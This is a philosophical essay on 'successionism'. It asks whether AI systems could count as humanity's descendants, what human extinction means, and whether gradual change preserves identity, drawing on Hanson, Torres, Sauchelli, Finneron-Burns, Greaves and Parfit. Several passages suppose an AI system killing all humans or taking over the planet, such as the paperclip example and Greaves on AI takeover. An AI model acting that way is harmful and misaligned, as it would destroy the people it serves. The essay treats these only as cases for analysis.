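A general account can also be stricter than Hanson's. Kim Sterelny and colleagues, whose work the encyclopedia describes, count something as a copy only if it comes from a process whose function is to preserve what the original does. A song that a young bird learns from an older one passes this test, but a kicked pebble doesn't. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, say that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. A forum post with the same title gives computer viruses as a marginal case, because they often don't mutate and have an intelligent designer. AI systems have designers too, so it is doubtful that they are as clear an example of Darwinian descent as Hanson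 suggests.

Hanson could give up the word "descendant" and still say that AI systems inherit a great deal from us. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a memetics blog, makes a more serious objection to his Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. In it, he defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. He claims that most human genes, in this sense, have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. He concludes that AI systems that take on our culture would pass on our genes, and that fighting them because they are strange would be a "huge evolutionary mistake".

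The blog objects that this conflates genetic and cultural inheritance, leaving open the question "Descendants on which lineage?" A human being carries many lines of inheritance, and one can continue while another ends. If AI systems replaced us, much of our culture might continue, but our DNA would not. Someone who objects to this outcome is favouring one line over another, which needn't be a mistake. The blog adds that the bacteria we excrete would also be our descendants on Hanson's scheme, and nobody gives them the priority they give a daughter.

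We already separate these lines of descent in ordinary life. A sperm donor may have thirty genetic children and never meet any of them, while a childless teacher shapes the minds of two thousand pupils. It would be silly to ask which of them really has descendants without saying what kind. Even if, as Hanson says, encoding our features in DNA was only ever a temporary choice, that is a poor reason to end it now.

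Hanson also argues that it makes no sense to oppose descendants who don't exist yet. He thinks it would be a mistake, for example, to forbid anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those on Earth. He concedes that once both groups exist, it might make sense to take your own group's side. But people can foresee a rivalry and reasonably act on it beforehand. A baker may reasonably decline to train an apprentice who plans to open a shop across the road, even though the rival shop doesn't exist yet.

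Even if AI systems are our descendants in whatever sense Hanson likes, that may not give us reason to care about them. He says that natural selection favours creatures who indulge their descendants, including very different ones. One reader answered that people rarely care about descendants as such. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of traits that humans share. Evolution may explain why we have certain feelings, but that doesn't show that we ought to have them or extend them to new cases. Couples who use contraception, for example, do nothing wrong even though it makes them less likely to pass on their genes.

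Hanson's argument does work against people who defend hostility to AI by saying that evolution gave us a well-founded fear of powerful strangers. If evolved instincts are a good guide, the instinct to indulge descendants should count as well. This gives us reason to distrust such appeals to instinct, but no reason to welcome AI.

*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* attributes much of the alarm about AI to fear of change in general. In it, Hanson asks whether it matters so much that our descendants come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, and adds that human descendants would also develop very different values. A commenter pointed out that his list of the main differences between the two futures omits the death of all humans. Hanson replied by asking how sure we are that human descendants would not kill earlier generations if culture changed much faster. We can't be certain,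 but very few grown children have killed their ageing parents, and advanced AI has no comparable track record.

### How much of an ancestor is left

DNA connects us to our distant descendants more weakly than most people suppose, which seems to support Hanson's argument. A person gets half their DNA from each parent and about a quarter from each grandparent. The expected share from an ancestor n generations back is (1/2)^n. Tomas got about an eighth of his DNA from his great-grandmother Ruth, leaving aside any changes doctors made to his mother's DNA. A descendant ten generations after Ruth would be expected to get about 0.1% from her.

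That is only an average. DNA passes down in chunks, and when there are more ancestors than chunks, some ancestors contribute nothing. Coop (2013), in *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?*, gives a rule of thumb that if we go back k generations, the DNA you got from your mother consists of roughly 22 + 33(k − 1) chunks. This is because it comes in 22 chromosomes (leaving out the sex chromosomes) and about 33 new breaks occur in each generation. For ten generations this gives 319 chunks, spread over 512 ancestors on your mother's side, or about 0.62 chunks each. In *How many genetic ancestors do I have?* (2013), Coop treats the number of chunks from one ancestor as random around this average, so the chance of getting none is about e^(−0.62), or 54%. Ruth would probably pass on nothing to any given descendant ten generations after her. By fifteen generations the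 chance of that is about 97%.

An ancestor's DNA can vanish from the whole population while everyone alive descends from her. Gravel and Steel (2014), in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, call such ancestors ghosts. They prove that as populations grow and more generations pass, the proportion of ghosts among everyone's common ancestors approaches 100%. Coop writes in *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017) that you descend from nearly everyone who lived more than a few thousand years ago, but relatively few of them left any trace in your genome.

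Ruth's share of each descendant's genome shrinks because other people supply the rest, and they are human too. Humanity's genes therefore don't fade away as hers do, so her shrinking share is no reason to think that little is lost if AI systems replace us. Someone born ten generations after Ruth has 1,024 places for ancestors in her generation of the family tree. Each place supplies 1/1,024 of the genome on average, and together they supply all of it. Apart from new mutations, a closed population gets all its DNA from its own earlier members. In the model in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, individuals' expected contributions to the ancestry of future generations differ, but they always add up to one.

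Ruth's genetic contribution to the population as a whole needn't shrink. If she and all her descendants had two children each, there would be 2^n descendants in generation n, each with an expected (1/2)^n of her DNA. These expected shares add up to one full genome in every generation, though chance may eventually remove some or all of her DNA. (In her actual family, with one child per generation, the total halves each generation.) *Individuals' expected genetic contributions to future generations* reports a similar pattern in 139 wild song sparrows on the island of Mandarte, where each bird's expected contribution to the population had largely stabilized within about thirteen years of hatching.

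Only DNA from outside humanity's gene pool would dilute it. If designers replaced a random 1% of everyone's genome in each generation, about 90% of the genome would still come from present humans after ten generations, and about half after sixty-nine. If AI systems replaced humans, no human DNA would remain. So Ruth can be content to have descendants who carry none of her DNA without being content for all human DNA to disappear.

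Still, Ruth's contentment suggests that she values what her descendants are like. A descendant with no DNA from her would have a genome almost identical to hers, because any two people's genomes are almost identical. He would get tired, fall in love and laugh at people falling over. Ruth needn't mind that he got these traits through other ancestors.

### What training on human text passes on

Hanson's case for AI depends on what AI systems inherit from our culture. In Quillette, he says we are giving them tendencies to express and value awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, music, markets, law, democracy, inquiry and liberty, and that they will tend to pass these on to the systems they build. He gives no evidence that AI systems have all of these tendencies.

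A language model starts as a network of artificial neurons with random numerical settings. Training repeatedly adjusts these settings so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. To predict recipes, proofs and quarrels well, it has to learn a good deal about how people cook, reason and quarrel. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings, which strengthens some habits and weakens others. The resulting model has our languages, jokes and moral vocabulary, and many of our facts and arguments. It may also have picked up our prejudices from the text it was trained on.

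A model can't learn from text what nobody wrote down. Most people who ever lived left no writing, and parents show each other how to hold a newborn's head more than they describe it. Models can also learn from pictures and recordings, but these don't give them a childhood or a body that gets hungry. Feelings are the hardest part of Hanson's list. A model can write a kind letter of condolence because it has learned how such letters go, and we can't tell from the letter whether anything feels sorry. That uncertainty hardly affects Hanson's definition, since he defines genes by the behaviour they code for, but it matters a great deal to a parent who hopes that love will continue.

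People can be heirs through texts alone. Scholars in ninth-century Baghdad translated Aristotle into Arabic, and philosophers there carried on his work without being Greek. But they already had a religion, as well as families and bodies like his, before they read him. An AI system owes more to human writing than they owed to Aristotle, because it would have no abilities without its training data, though it has less in common with the writers than they had with him. Whether its successors will keep what it has inherited depends on what their builders select for, so Hanson's prediction that AI systems will pass these features on needs a separate argument.

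### Whether descent matters in itself

Suppose that one of two civilisations will replace us. One consists of AI systems trained on our writing. The other evolved near a distant star and has never heard of us, but by coincidence its members have the same jokes, music and sense of fairness as the AI systems. Many people would prefer the AI systems, perhaps because they would remember us and could read Ruth's letters as part of their own past. But remembering us is a feature that the AI systems might lose. If they forgot where they came from, there would be much less reason to prefer them.

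We might still have some reason to prefer successors with the right history. People value a grandmother's wedding ring above a perfect replica, and they may value such successors for the same reason. But I don't expect this to matter much compared with whether the successors are kind, or whether they feel anything at all.

Descent matters more for what we owe other beings. If we create conscious AI systems that can suffer, we are responsible for them in a way that we are not for the inhabitants of a distant planet, even if the two are very alike. Parents have a similar responsibility for a child who takes after neither of them.

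## When humanity counts as having survived

Suppose that in a thousand years nobody like Ruth is alive, and the Earth belongs to altered descendants of Mira, software people like Isa, and AI systems like the one that ran Mira's house. We could know everything about these beings and still disagree about whether humanity had survived, because "humanity" can mean a biological species, a wider group of related species, a kind of mind, or a species living in a certain way.

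People who seem to agree about extinction may therefore want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that two people can both say we should avoid human extinction but mean different things by it. One may mean the end of Homo sapiens, and the other the end of both Homo sapiens and all descendants with certain properties. The second person might be working on a posthuman species to replace ours, which would horrify the first. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argues that some notable signatories would not mind if Homo sapiens disappeared, provided the right successors took over. The statement doesn't define extinction, so people who hold that view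 and people who find it monstrous could both sign it sincerely.

### Membership of Homo sapiens

On the simplest criterion, humanity survives as long as any member of Homo sapiens is alive. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, starts from this definition, which is close to the dictionary's. The criterion is easy to apply and doesn't require any particular abilities, so a newborn baby and a man with advanced dementia are as human as a professor.

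Its first difficulty is the word "species". The philosopher Rueda writes in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* that the concept is controversial but generally involves shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. Mira meets all three conditions, since she can have a child with an unaltered man. But if doctors kept altering embryos, perhaps adding genes from other animals, the heritable changes could add up until altered and unaltered people could no longer have viable children together. The altered people would then be a new species.

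Suppose a treatment prevents cancer, but treated people can have children only with each other. Everyone chooses it, and a few generations later no untreated people are left. By the simplest criterion, the ability to interbreed with us, Homo sapiens is extinct. But the treated people speak our languages, tell our jokes and put flowers on our graves, and it would be very odd to tell them that humanity had died out.

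Rueda counts the replacement of our species by an enhanced one as human extinction, and he considers whether we might have a duty to bring it about. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents should have the children with the best prospects of a good life. If so, perhaps humanity should have the best successors it can, even if humanity itself would cease to exist. Rueda rejects this duty. Many people would refuse to take part, so two species might have to live side by side, perhaps violently. Earlier generations would make sacrifices for a benefit that might never arrive. And we don't know what posthumans would value. Rueda's ethical conclusion doesn't depend on calling the change extinction, because these objections concern its harms and benefits and would be just as good if we said that humanity had survived.

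### Lineages that end and lineages that change

The cancer treatment seems harmless because nobody's line of descent ended. When the last dodos died, their lineage (the chain of ancestors and descendants) stopped. One group of dinosaurs, however, has a lineage that continues today in birds such as sparrows, even though the dinosaur species themselves no longer exist. Palaeontologists sometimes call this kind of disappearance pseudoextinction.

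When a whole species slowly evolves into another, the old one doesn't die at any particular moment. Every mother in the line belongs to the same species as her baby, and biologists looking back have to decide where to change the name. If our descendants became a new species in this way, no generation would experience anything like an extinction.

Torres distinguishes at least six types of extinction, of which three matter most here. Terminal extinction happens if Homo sapiens disappears forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if its successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, uses "terminal extinction" more narrowly, for cases in which we leave no successors, and "phyletic extinction" for cases in which Homo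 sapiens becomes a new posthuman species.

In one of Torres's examples, genetic engineering produces posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining Homo sapiens then die out. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction. In another, an AI system kills everyone and then does nothing but make paperclips. Since the AI is a successor of a sort, this isn't final extinction either, but it is normative extinction for anyone who thinks a worthwhile successor must do more than make paperclips.

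In the first example, one human lineage changes into the posthumans, while the lineage of the unaltered people ends. Part of the human line continues in the posthumans because they had human ancestors. Saying only that humanity evolved leaves out the families who died childless.

Normative extinction differs from the other kinds of extinction because nobody could detect it by observation alone. A biologist could find out that Homo sapiens had disappeared and that nothing had replaced it. But two biologists who knew all the same facts about our successors could disagree about whether normative extinction had happened, if one thought successors ought to have a sense of humour and the other didn't.

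### Species properly related to ours

A second criterion allows for evolution. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Sauchelli thinks that people who warn of threats to humanity need a conception of "us" wide enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. He imagines that environmental damage leads all our successors to develop new heritable traits, and biologists rightly classify them as a new species. They still appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people in the debate would not call this our extinction.

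Sauchelli therefore defines a property, H, which an organism has if it belongs to Homo sapiens or to another biological kind that is properly related to Homo sapiens. On this criterion, humanity survives as long as something has H. The proper relation involves ancestry, but he allows it to involve cultural features too, such as the ability to appreciate and develop what we have made.

Whether humanity has survived depends on what "properly related" means. In five million years our descendants might have split into two species, one that composes symphonies and another that lives in trees and has no language. If ancestry is enough, humanity could survive through the tree-dwellers even after the composers died out. If culture is necessary too, only the composers have H. But AI systems can also have a close cultural relation to us, so a defender of H would then need a reason, perhaps from a theory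 of what we are, to insist that our successors be organisms.

### Animals or minds

Sauchelli considers two such theories. Animalism is the view that each of us is a living human organism. (Some animalists leave out "living", so that a corpse may still be one of us.) An organism can exchange its parts over the years, as long as enough of its internal organisation continues. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which persists through links of memory, intention and character. Supporters of this approach disagree about which links matter, how many of them must hold, whether they must add up to something like a life story, and whether they must run through the same brain. (Derek Parfit's work on such links also asks what happens when one mind branches into two.)

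If a patient has permanently lost all mental life but machines keep her body going, an animalist says that she is still there, while a supporter of the psychological approach says that she has gone. They also disagree about brain transplants. If surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another body, and the person who woke up remembered her kitchen and asked for Daniel, many people would say that Ruth had a new body. This is awkward for animalists, because most of the original organism would have been left behind.

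Some scientists seem to treat animalism as the only scientific option, apparently because they think the only alternative is an immaterial soul. Sauchelli answers that a mind can depend entirely on physical processes and still be distinct from the whole organism, since either may end before the other.

He begins his argument about extinction by assuming that "humanity" and "us" refer to the same beings. We care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. If the assumption is right, we can use a theory of what we are to determine whose disappearance would be humanity's extinction.

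Animalists who think that we are essentially members of Homo sapiens must say that evolving into another species would be the end of us. They can avoid this by widening the theory to count any living organism of our species, or of a properly related one, as one of us. Sauchelli calls this view H-animalism. He leaves open whether it is plausible, because belonging to one species or another on an open-ended list may not be the kind of property that determines what we fundamentally are.

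Replacing bodies with machinery also poses a problem for H-animalism. Sauchelli imagines that the environment suddenly deteriorates, and that the only way to keep our brains working is to replace the rest of our bodies, bit by bit, with non-biological material. Because so little of the old biological organisation continues, he thinks an H-animalist must say that the original organisms have ceased to exist and humanity has gone extinct, even if everybody's memories are intact and even if these people later return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, in which case they should prefer some version of the psychological approach.

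An animalist could reply that a living brain is still an organism, only a much smaller one, just as someone who loses both legs becomes a smaller organism. But then the organism would presumably go wherever its brain went, and Ruth would wake up in the new body after all. In such cases, animalism would be closer to the psychological approach than it first appears.

On the psychological approach, different events count as extinctions. If uploading preserves people, everyone could stop being biological without anybody dying. Having H would then be a fact about our present condition, like living on Earth, and we could survive losing it. Transhumanists who expect to survive as software therefore can't consistently hold that humanity ends when the last organism with H dies, because the future they hope for would then be an extinction.

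The psychological approach also adds to the disasters that we might not survive. If our survival requires continuity of memory, an event that permanently erased everyone's memories could end us all, even if it left eight billion healthy bodies. An animalist would call the event a catastrophe but say that everyone survived it.

Some supporters of the psychological approach believe that minds like ours can exist only in living nervous systems. They can keep a biological definition by amending H to mention such a nervous system, and Sauchelli calls the amended property H*. Their definition would pick out the right beings if they are right about the laws of nature. But it would mention a nervous system only because minds happen to need one.

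### When an AI could be one of us

According to both animalism and H-animalism, a non-biological AI system can't be one of us, however clever or kind it is. If only such systems remained, humanity would be extinct.

The psychological approach gives no single answer, because the answer depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness needs living tissue, only an AI system with the right biological material could count as one of us, and the systems that people usually worry about have none. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. On their view, an AI system that was conscious and had continuing memories, intentions and character might be one of us. Sauchelli suggests that we might think of such systems as exceptionally gifted relatives. If a pandemic killed every member of Homo sapiens through no fault of the AI systems,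 a functionalist could think this better for humanity than the same pandemic in a world without AI, since some of us would still be alive.

Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, can be part of humanity. He isn't yet convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that AI systems might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do.

The functionalist argument has a gap, though. Consciousness and continuing memories may be what keeps Ruth in existence from one day to the next, but creatures on a distant planet might stay in existence in the same way without being part of humanity. A theory of what kind of thing each of us is therefore doesn't settle who belongs to humanity. Animalists settle this by naming a species. Supporters of the psychological approach need another criterion, such as a close resemblance to human minds or some form of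 descent from us. The AI systems most likely to qualify would then be those that think much as we do and learned to do so from us.

### Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

Unlike Sauchelli, who starts from what we are, Finneron-Burns starts from what people value about humanity. She describes three futures in which she thinks humanity is over, even though Homo sapiens still exists. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely feed themselves and can't rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can use complex language, make art or do science. In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government.

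She also discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which people go on existing but each generation starts from scratch, unaware of any before it. Frick says the human species survives in this case but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. His example makes a good case for including culture in what has to survive. Daniel could be healthy in such a world, but he would know nothing of Ruth, and nothing she had learned would be passed on to him.

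These cases may suggest that humanity consists of certain abilities and achievements. If so, uploads or conscious AI systems that reasoned, made discoveries and flourished could continue humanity after the last human died. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in 2017, arguing that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives. Finneron-Burns instead defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end if machines replaced every human, even if the machines could do everything we do.

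Her reason for including bodies comes from Bernard Williams, who distinguishes objective from subjective value. It may not matter objectively which species does physics or writes operas, but it may still matter to us that humans do these things, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

Sauchelli is unpersuaded, because he thinks we need a sufficiently strong ground for caring about such kinship before it can be a proper reason for choosing one policy over another. He is right that a feeling of kinship isn't enough to justify acting on it, since many people have felt kinship with their own race and treated everyone else abominably. But Finneron-Burns can accept this and keep her definition, which needs only to reflect what people do value about humanity. It doesn't have to settle whether they are entitled to favour their own species.

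The flourishing condition is a bigger weakness. Suppose that the world government in Hell on Earth falls after a hundred years, and the grandchildren of its victims live well. By Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity would have gone extinct and then come back, although the same families had been there all along. Saying that humanity survived a terrible century is more natural. In discussing Frick, Finneron-Burns mentions the alternative that flourishing gives humanity its value without being part of what humanity is. On this view, humanity still exists in Hell on Earth, in a dreadful state, which seems the better description.

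Last Man Standing doesn't require a new definition either. Biologists call a species functionally extinct when too few members remain for it to recover, so even the simplest criterion can explain why the case is bleak. The Stupid Virus gives her more support. If the infection were permanent, the infected would be healthy animals of our species who could never again tell a story or keep a promise, and it would be strange to reassure anyone that humanity had survived.

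### How Ord and Greaves extend "humanity"

Other philosophers extend the term in the direction that Finneron-Burns resists. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he doesn't mean to exclude successors to Homo sapiens. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he writes, "the term 'humanity' in my definition should be taken to include them".

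Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, first considers the idea that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. Humanity must go extinct eventually, because the universe won't support life for ever, so only a premature extinction is a catastrophe. And if Homo sapiens evolved into a distinct species, this would not in itself be a cause for concern. Nor need it be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if enhanced posthumans, AI systems or even a mutated competitor species took our place, provided that they were intelligent and sentient. Greaves concludes that the best definition based on extinction is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". (She thinks a full definition must also cover disasters without extinction, such as permanent global tyranny.)

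Unlike Ord, who requires the new moral agents to come from us, Greaves requires only that our successors come from Earth. If a pandemic killed everyone and raccoons evolved intelligence and built the next civilisation, life of the kind she describes would continue, though hardly anyone would say that humanity had survived. Greaves could accept this, because in this paper she is defining a catastrophe, and a disaster for humanity might not be one for the world as a whole. In an earlier paper with William MacAskill, which Torres quotes, she does extend the word "human" to cover both Homo sapiens and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones.

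Torres concludes from this that if an AI system with the required moral status killed all eight billion of us, and it counted as our descendant, "human extinction" would not have occurred. Torres compares such an event to genocide rather than to the murder of all humanity. Greaves and MacAskill can still condemn the killing as strongly as anyone, and they are free to define a word as they like if they explain it, but their definition can't show that we would survive. Similarly, if the Smiths decided that "the Smiths" included whoever lived in their house after them, "the Smiths" might never die out, but the present family still could.

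How much the definition of humanity matters depends partly on what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the resulting state of Being Extinct. According to what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, so the killings are equally bad whether or not the killer counts as human. According to further-loss views, the state is also bad because of what the world would then lack, such as future happy lives, art or a completed scientific theory of the universe. But we don't have to decide whether to call our successors human to ask whether they would supply those things. The label "human" matters in itself only to people who value humanity's existence for its own sake, apart from anything humans do or enjoy.

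### Five cases compared

In each case below, the beings described are the only ones left. The third criterion requires a conscious mind that works much like ours and comes from us in some way.

| Case | Homo sapiens | Property H | The right kind of mind | Finneron-Burns's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow evolution into a new species that keeps our culture | Extinct | Survives | Survives | Extinct if "human" means Homo sapiens |
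| Gradual replacement of the body by machinery, with the upper brain intact | Extinct, unless a living brain is an organism | Extinct, unless a living brain is an organism | Survives | Extinct, unless a mostly artificial body is a human body |
| Human bodies with an alien psychology | Survives | Survives | Extinct | Survives only if they have reason and culture and flourish |
| Conscious AI raised on human culture | Extinct | Extinct | Survives, if functionalism is true and cultural descent is enough | Extinct |
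| AI without consciousness | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct |

All four criteria give the same result for AI without consciousness. Greaves notes that a takeover by such AI might still not be a catastrophe if the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives.

Slow evolution is a problem for Finneron-Burns's definition. By "humans" she means members of Homo sapiens, so humanity would end if we evolved into another species. But she also remarks that most scholars of existential risk would probably see nothing particularly bad in our evolving into another species of Homo, and she takes this as a sign that people don't really care about the species itself. She could solve the problem by allowing any body with H, since kinship, her reason for including bodies, extends easily to distant descendants who look and live much as we do.

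The children in *Childhood's End* have an alien psychology, but until they leave the Earth they also have human bodies and human parents, so by the first two criteria humanity lives on in them. Anyone who thinks the Greggsons are watching the end of humanity must therefore deny that biology is enough. Biology could still be necessary, though. Finneron-Burns, for one, thinks humanity needs human bodies and a good deal else.

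Replacing the body with machinery is a better test of whether biology is necessary. Suppose machinery has replaced all of Daniel except his upper brain, and he still does the crossword and argues with Mira about the heating. If everyone alive were like Daniel, it would be hard to believe that humanity had gone extinct, because these are the same people who were human before their operations. This is some evidence that humanity can outlast most of the human body. It is much weaker evidence about conscious AI raised on human culture, since no such AI was ever one of us. But if Daniel's generation is still part of humanity, its members may reasonably ask why their children should not be, and that makes it harder to exclude Isa, who never had a body to replace.

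## Gradual change, branching and the chain of generations

If Daniel still belongs to humanity with a mostly artificial body, and Isa belongs because her parents do, the same reasoning covers Isa's descendants. Each step seems harmless, yet together they could lead to beings we would never have accepted as human if we had met them without the steps in between. Some people distrust the steps for this reason, while others think a great change is acceptable because it happens in small steps.

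### Chimpanzees and llamas

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, but she would accept an extremely gradual improvement of humanity. Each generation would have to endorse the next and give rise to it, so that nobody gets replaced at any particular moment. She compares this to chimpanzees evolving into humans (strictly speaking, both descend from an ape that lived several million years ago). She contrasts this gradual change with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

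Most people will probably share her reaction, but the two cases differ in several ways. The llamas may have evolved as slowly as we did, but the chimpanzees in the second story have no descendants, and they never agreed to be sterilised.

We can vary the story to test whether pace matters. Suppose the chimpanzees choose to have slightly fewer young each century, llamas fill the gaps, and the last chimpanzee dies after ten thousand years. The change is gradual, but the chimpanzees have still died out and been replaced by animals that aren't their descendants. Now suppose instead that all the chimpanzee mothers in Africa start giving birth to human babies one spring. This change is abrupt, but the babies are the chimpanzees' own children. Anyone who thinks the gradual replacement is worse than the abrupt change cares more about descent than about pace.

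Panickssery also imagines that engineers upload her and her family to a computer, which simulates their lives and evolution at enormous speed, and that their remote descendants then come out and repopulate the world. She thinks this might be fine if the simulation had no bugs and the uploads lived lives as real as ours. But she thinks the computer would have to simulate every intermediate person in full, because she values her children for themselves and not only for the grandchildren they might produce. She then imagines editing her own genes one at a time until she becomes her own remote descendant. She is unsure about this, but thinks she might accept it if she could reflect seriously on each step and endorse it.

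The simulation goes through all the same small steps in less time, so change can happen in small steps without being slow. The gene editing also happens in small steps, but it involves no generations, because nobody is born or dies.

### Connectedness and continuity

Derek Parfit's work on personal identity helps to explain what small steps preserve. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes the direct psychological links between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the action that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness means that direct links hold between two times, and it comes in degrees. Continuity requires a chain of such links. A man may remember nothing of an earlier day and still have continuity of memory with it, if on every day since then he has remembered the day before.

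In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counts connectedness as strong if there are at least half as many direct links from one day to the next as there are in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Ruth at eighty is continuous with the girl she was at five, although they may share almost no memories or plans. Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity.

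Parfit compared people with nations. In his view, a nation's survival just involves the continuity of such things as its people and its political system. The Norman Conquest weakened these continuities in England, and once we know how much each was weakened, there is nothing left to find out about whether a nation ceased to exist. Many people resist this view about themselves, because they feel that some future person must either be them or not. The view is easier to accept about humanity, which is more like a nation than like a person.

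The links between generations are different, however. Daniel doesn't remember Ruth's childhood, only her stories about it. They are connected by a language, various skills and institutions, some unfinished projects and very similar bodies. Also, when a population loses a tenth of its features, everyone may have changed slightly, or a tenth of the people may have changed completely. In the second case, most people are the same as before, but some of their neighbours have become strangers to them.

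The most important difference is that nobody lives through the whole change. Five-year-old Ruth had a personal stake in the old woman's life because it was going to be hers, but nobody in Ruth's generation will turn into Isa. If Ruth's remote descendants have little in common with her, she has lost none of her own character, and their lives matter as much to them as hers did to her.

### How small losses add up

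Suppose each generation keeps a random 90% of its predecessor's features and never regains a lost one. The share of the original features left after n generations is then 0.9^n, which is 53% after six generations and 48% after seven. If we borrow Parfit's threshold of one half for strong connection, the seventh generation is not strongly connected to the starting generation, even though every generation is strongly connected to the one before it. After 22 generations, or about 550 years, only about 10% of the original features remain.

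This result depends heavily on assuming that every feature is equally at risk. Suppose instead that each generation keeps 99.9% of one half of the features and 80% of the other half. The first generation again loses about 10%, but the long-run result is quite different.

| Generations | Share left if all features are equally at risk | Share left if half are very stable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
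| 7 | 48% | 60% |
| 22 | 10% | 49% |

In the last row of the right-hand column, nearly all the stable features survive and almost none of the others do. So we can infer little from the size of a single step about where a long series of steps will end. Two populations could be changing equally fast today, even if one will eventually lose almost everything and the other will stabilize. Lost features can sometimes return. Hebrew had no native speakers for many centuries before it became an everyday language again, which was possible because people had kept its texts.

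### Whether small steps preserve identity

Small steps are appealing partly because they seem to keep a thing in existence. In one of Parfit's examples, workers repair a wooden ship in harbour, bit by bit, until after fifty years it contains none of its original wood. It is still the same ship, but if they had burned it and built a replica from new timber, the replica would be a different ship.

But in another of his examples, an artist paints a self-portrait and then repaints it until it has become a portrait of his father. The self-portrait no longer exists, and that would be true even if he had changed one brushstroke a day for ten years. A caterpillar survives becoming a butterfly, although the two look less alike than the two portraits do. Whether a thing survives a series of changes depends on what kind of thing it is. To decide whether humanity is more like the ship or the painting,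 we need to know the criteria for humanity's survival, and we can't learn those from how small the steps are.

Small steps guarantee continuity, but they could lead to very different successors. Isa's line could gradually become AI systems, and engineers could probably build a similar chain from Ruth to a machine that cares only about paperclips. If nearly every possible successor could be continuous with us, continuity can't help us much in choosing between them. Connectedness distinguishes between successors better, but small steps don't preserve it. If only 10% of our features remain, we are equally connected to our successors whether the rest disappeared in one leap or over 22 generations.

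### Whether each generation endorses the next

Panickssery's demand that each generation endorse the next may be a better reason for small steps. Ruth can get to know a son who differs from her a little and form a sensible opinion of him, which she can't do with a being unlike anyone she has ever met.

Even if each generation approves of the next, the changes can add up to something the first generation would have rejected. Ruth approves of Daniel, Daniel approves of Mira, and Mira approves of Tomas, but this doesn't show that Ruth would approve of Tomas's great-grandchildren. Suppose each generation cares slightly less about unaltered people than its parents did, and the parents find the difference tolerable. After twenty generations, the concern may have vanished. That would have horrified Ruth, even though no parent accepted a much bigger change than parents usually do.

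The approval of the people at the end doesn't help much either, as one of Parfit's examples shows. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, and to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might well feel still bound by her promise to the young man she married.

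The middle-aged landowner is no doubt satisfied with his opinions, but his satisfaction results from the change the young man feared. A successor population that had lost its concern for others might be equally satisfied with itself. Still, Ruth has less authority over her descendants than the young Russian has over his later self. As Parfit notes, most of us think our children are not bound by our commitments.

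Defenders of gradual change can reply that human history already looks like this. An English villager of 1475, about 22 generations ago, would have been appalled to learn that most of her descendants would stop going to church and that many would see nothing wrong with divorce. Most of the parents in between probably grumbled about their children and accepted them. If her disapproval were enough to condemn the whole series, it would condemn us. Hanson similarly objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that common arguments for expecting AI systems to lack our values "prove way too much", because they apply to any descendants who change.

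This reply succeeds against the idea that the first generation has a veto over everything that follows, but it doesn't show that every endorsed series is acceptable. The villager's descendants still get hungry, fall in love and grieve for their dead, because human bodies and brains have hardly changed since 1475. History so far therefore resembles the right-hand column of the table, with many very stable features. Radical enhancement could change those features too, and their survival through every past change is no evidence that they would survive this one. An argument can apply to both human and AI descendants, as Hanson says, and still give much more reason to worry about one than the other.

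Ruth might also endorse a procedure instead of a result, and be content for each generation to decide for itself. The founders of a country can similarly accept that later parliaments will pass laws they would have hated. But founders usually also write a constitution that limits what those parliaments can do, and Ruth could reasonably insist on limits too, for example that no generation make its children incapable of objecting to what it has done to them.

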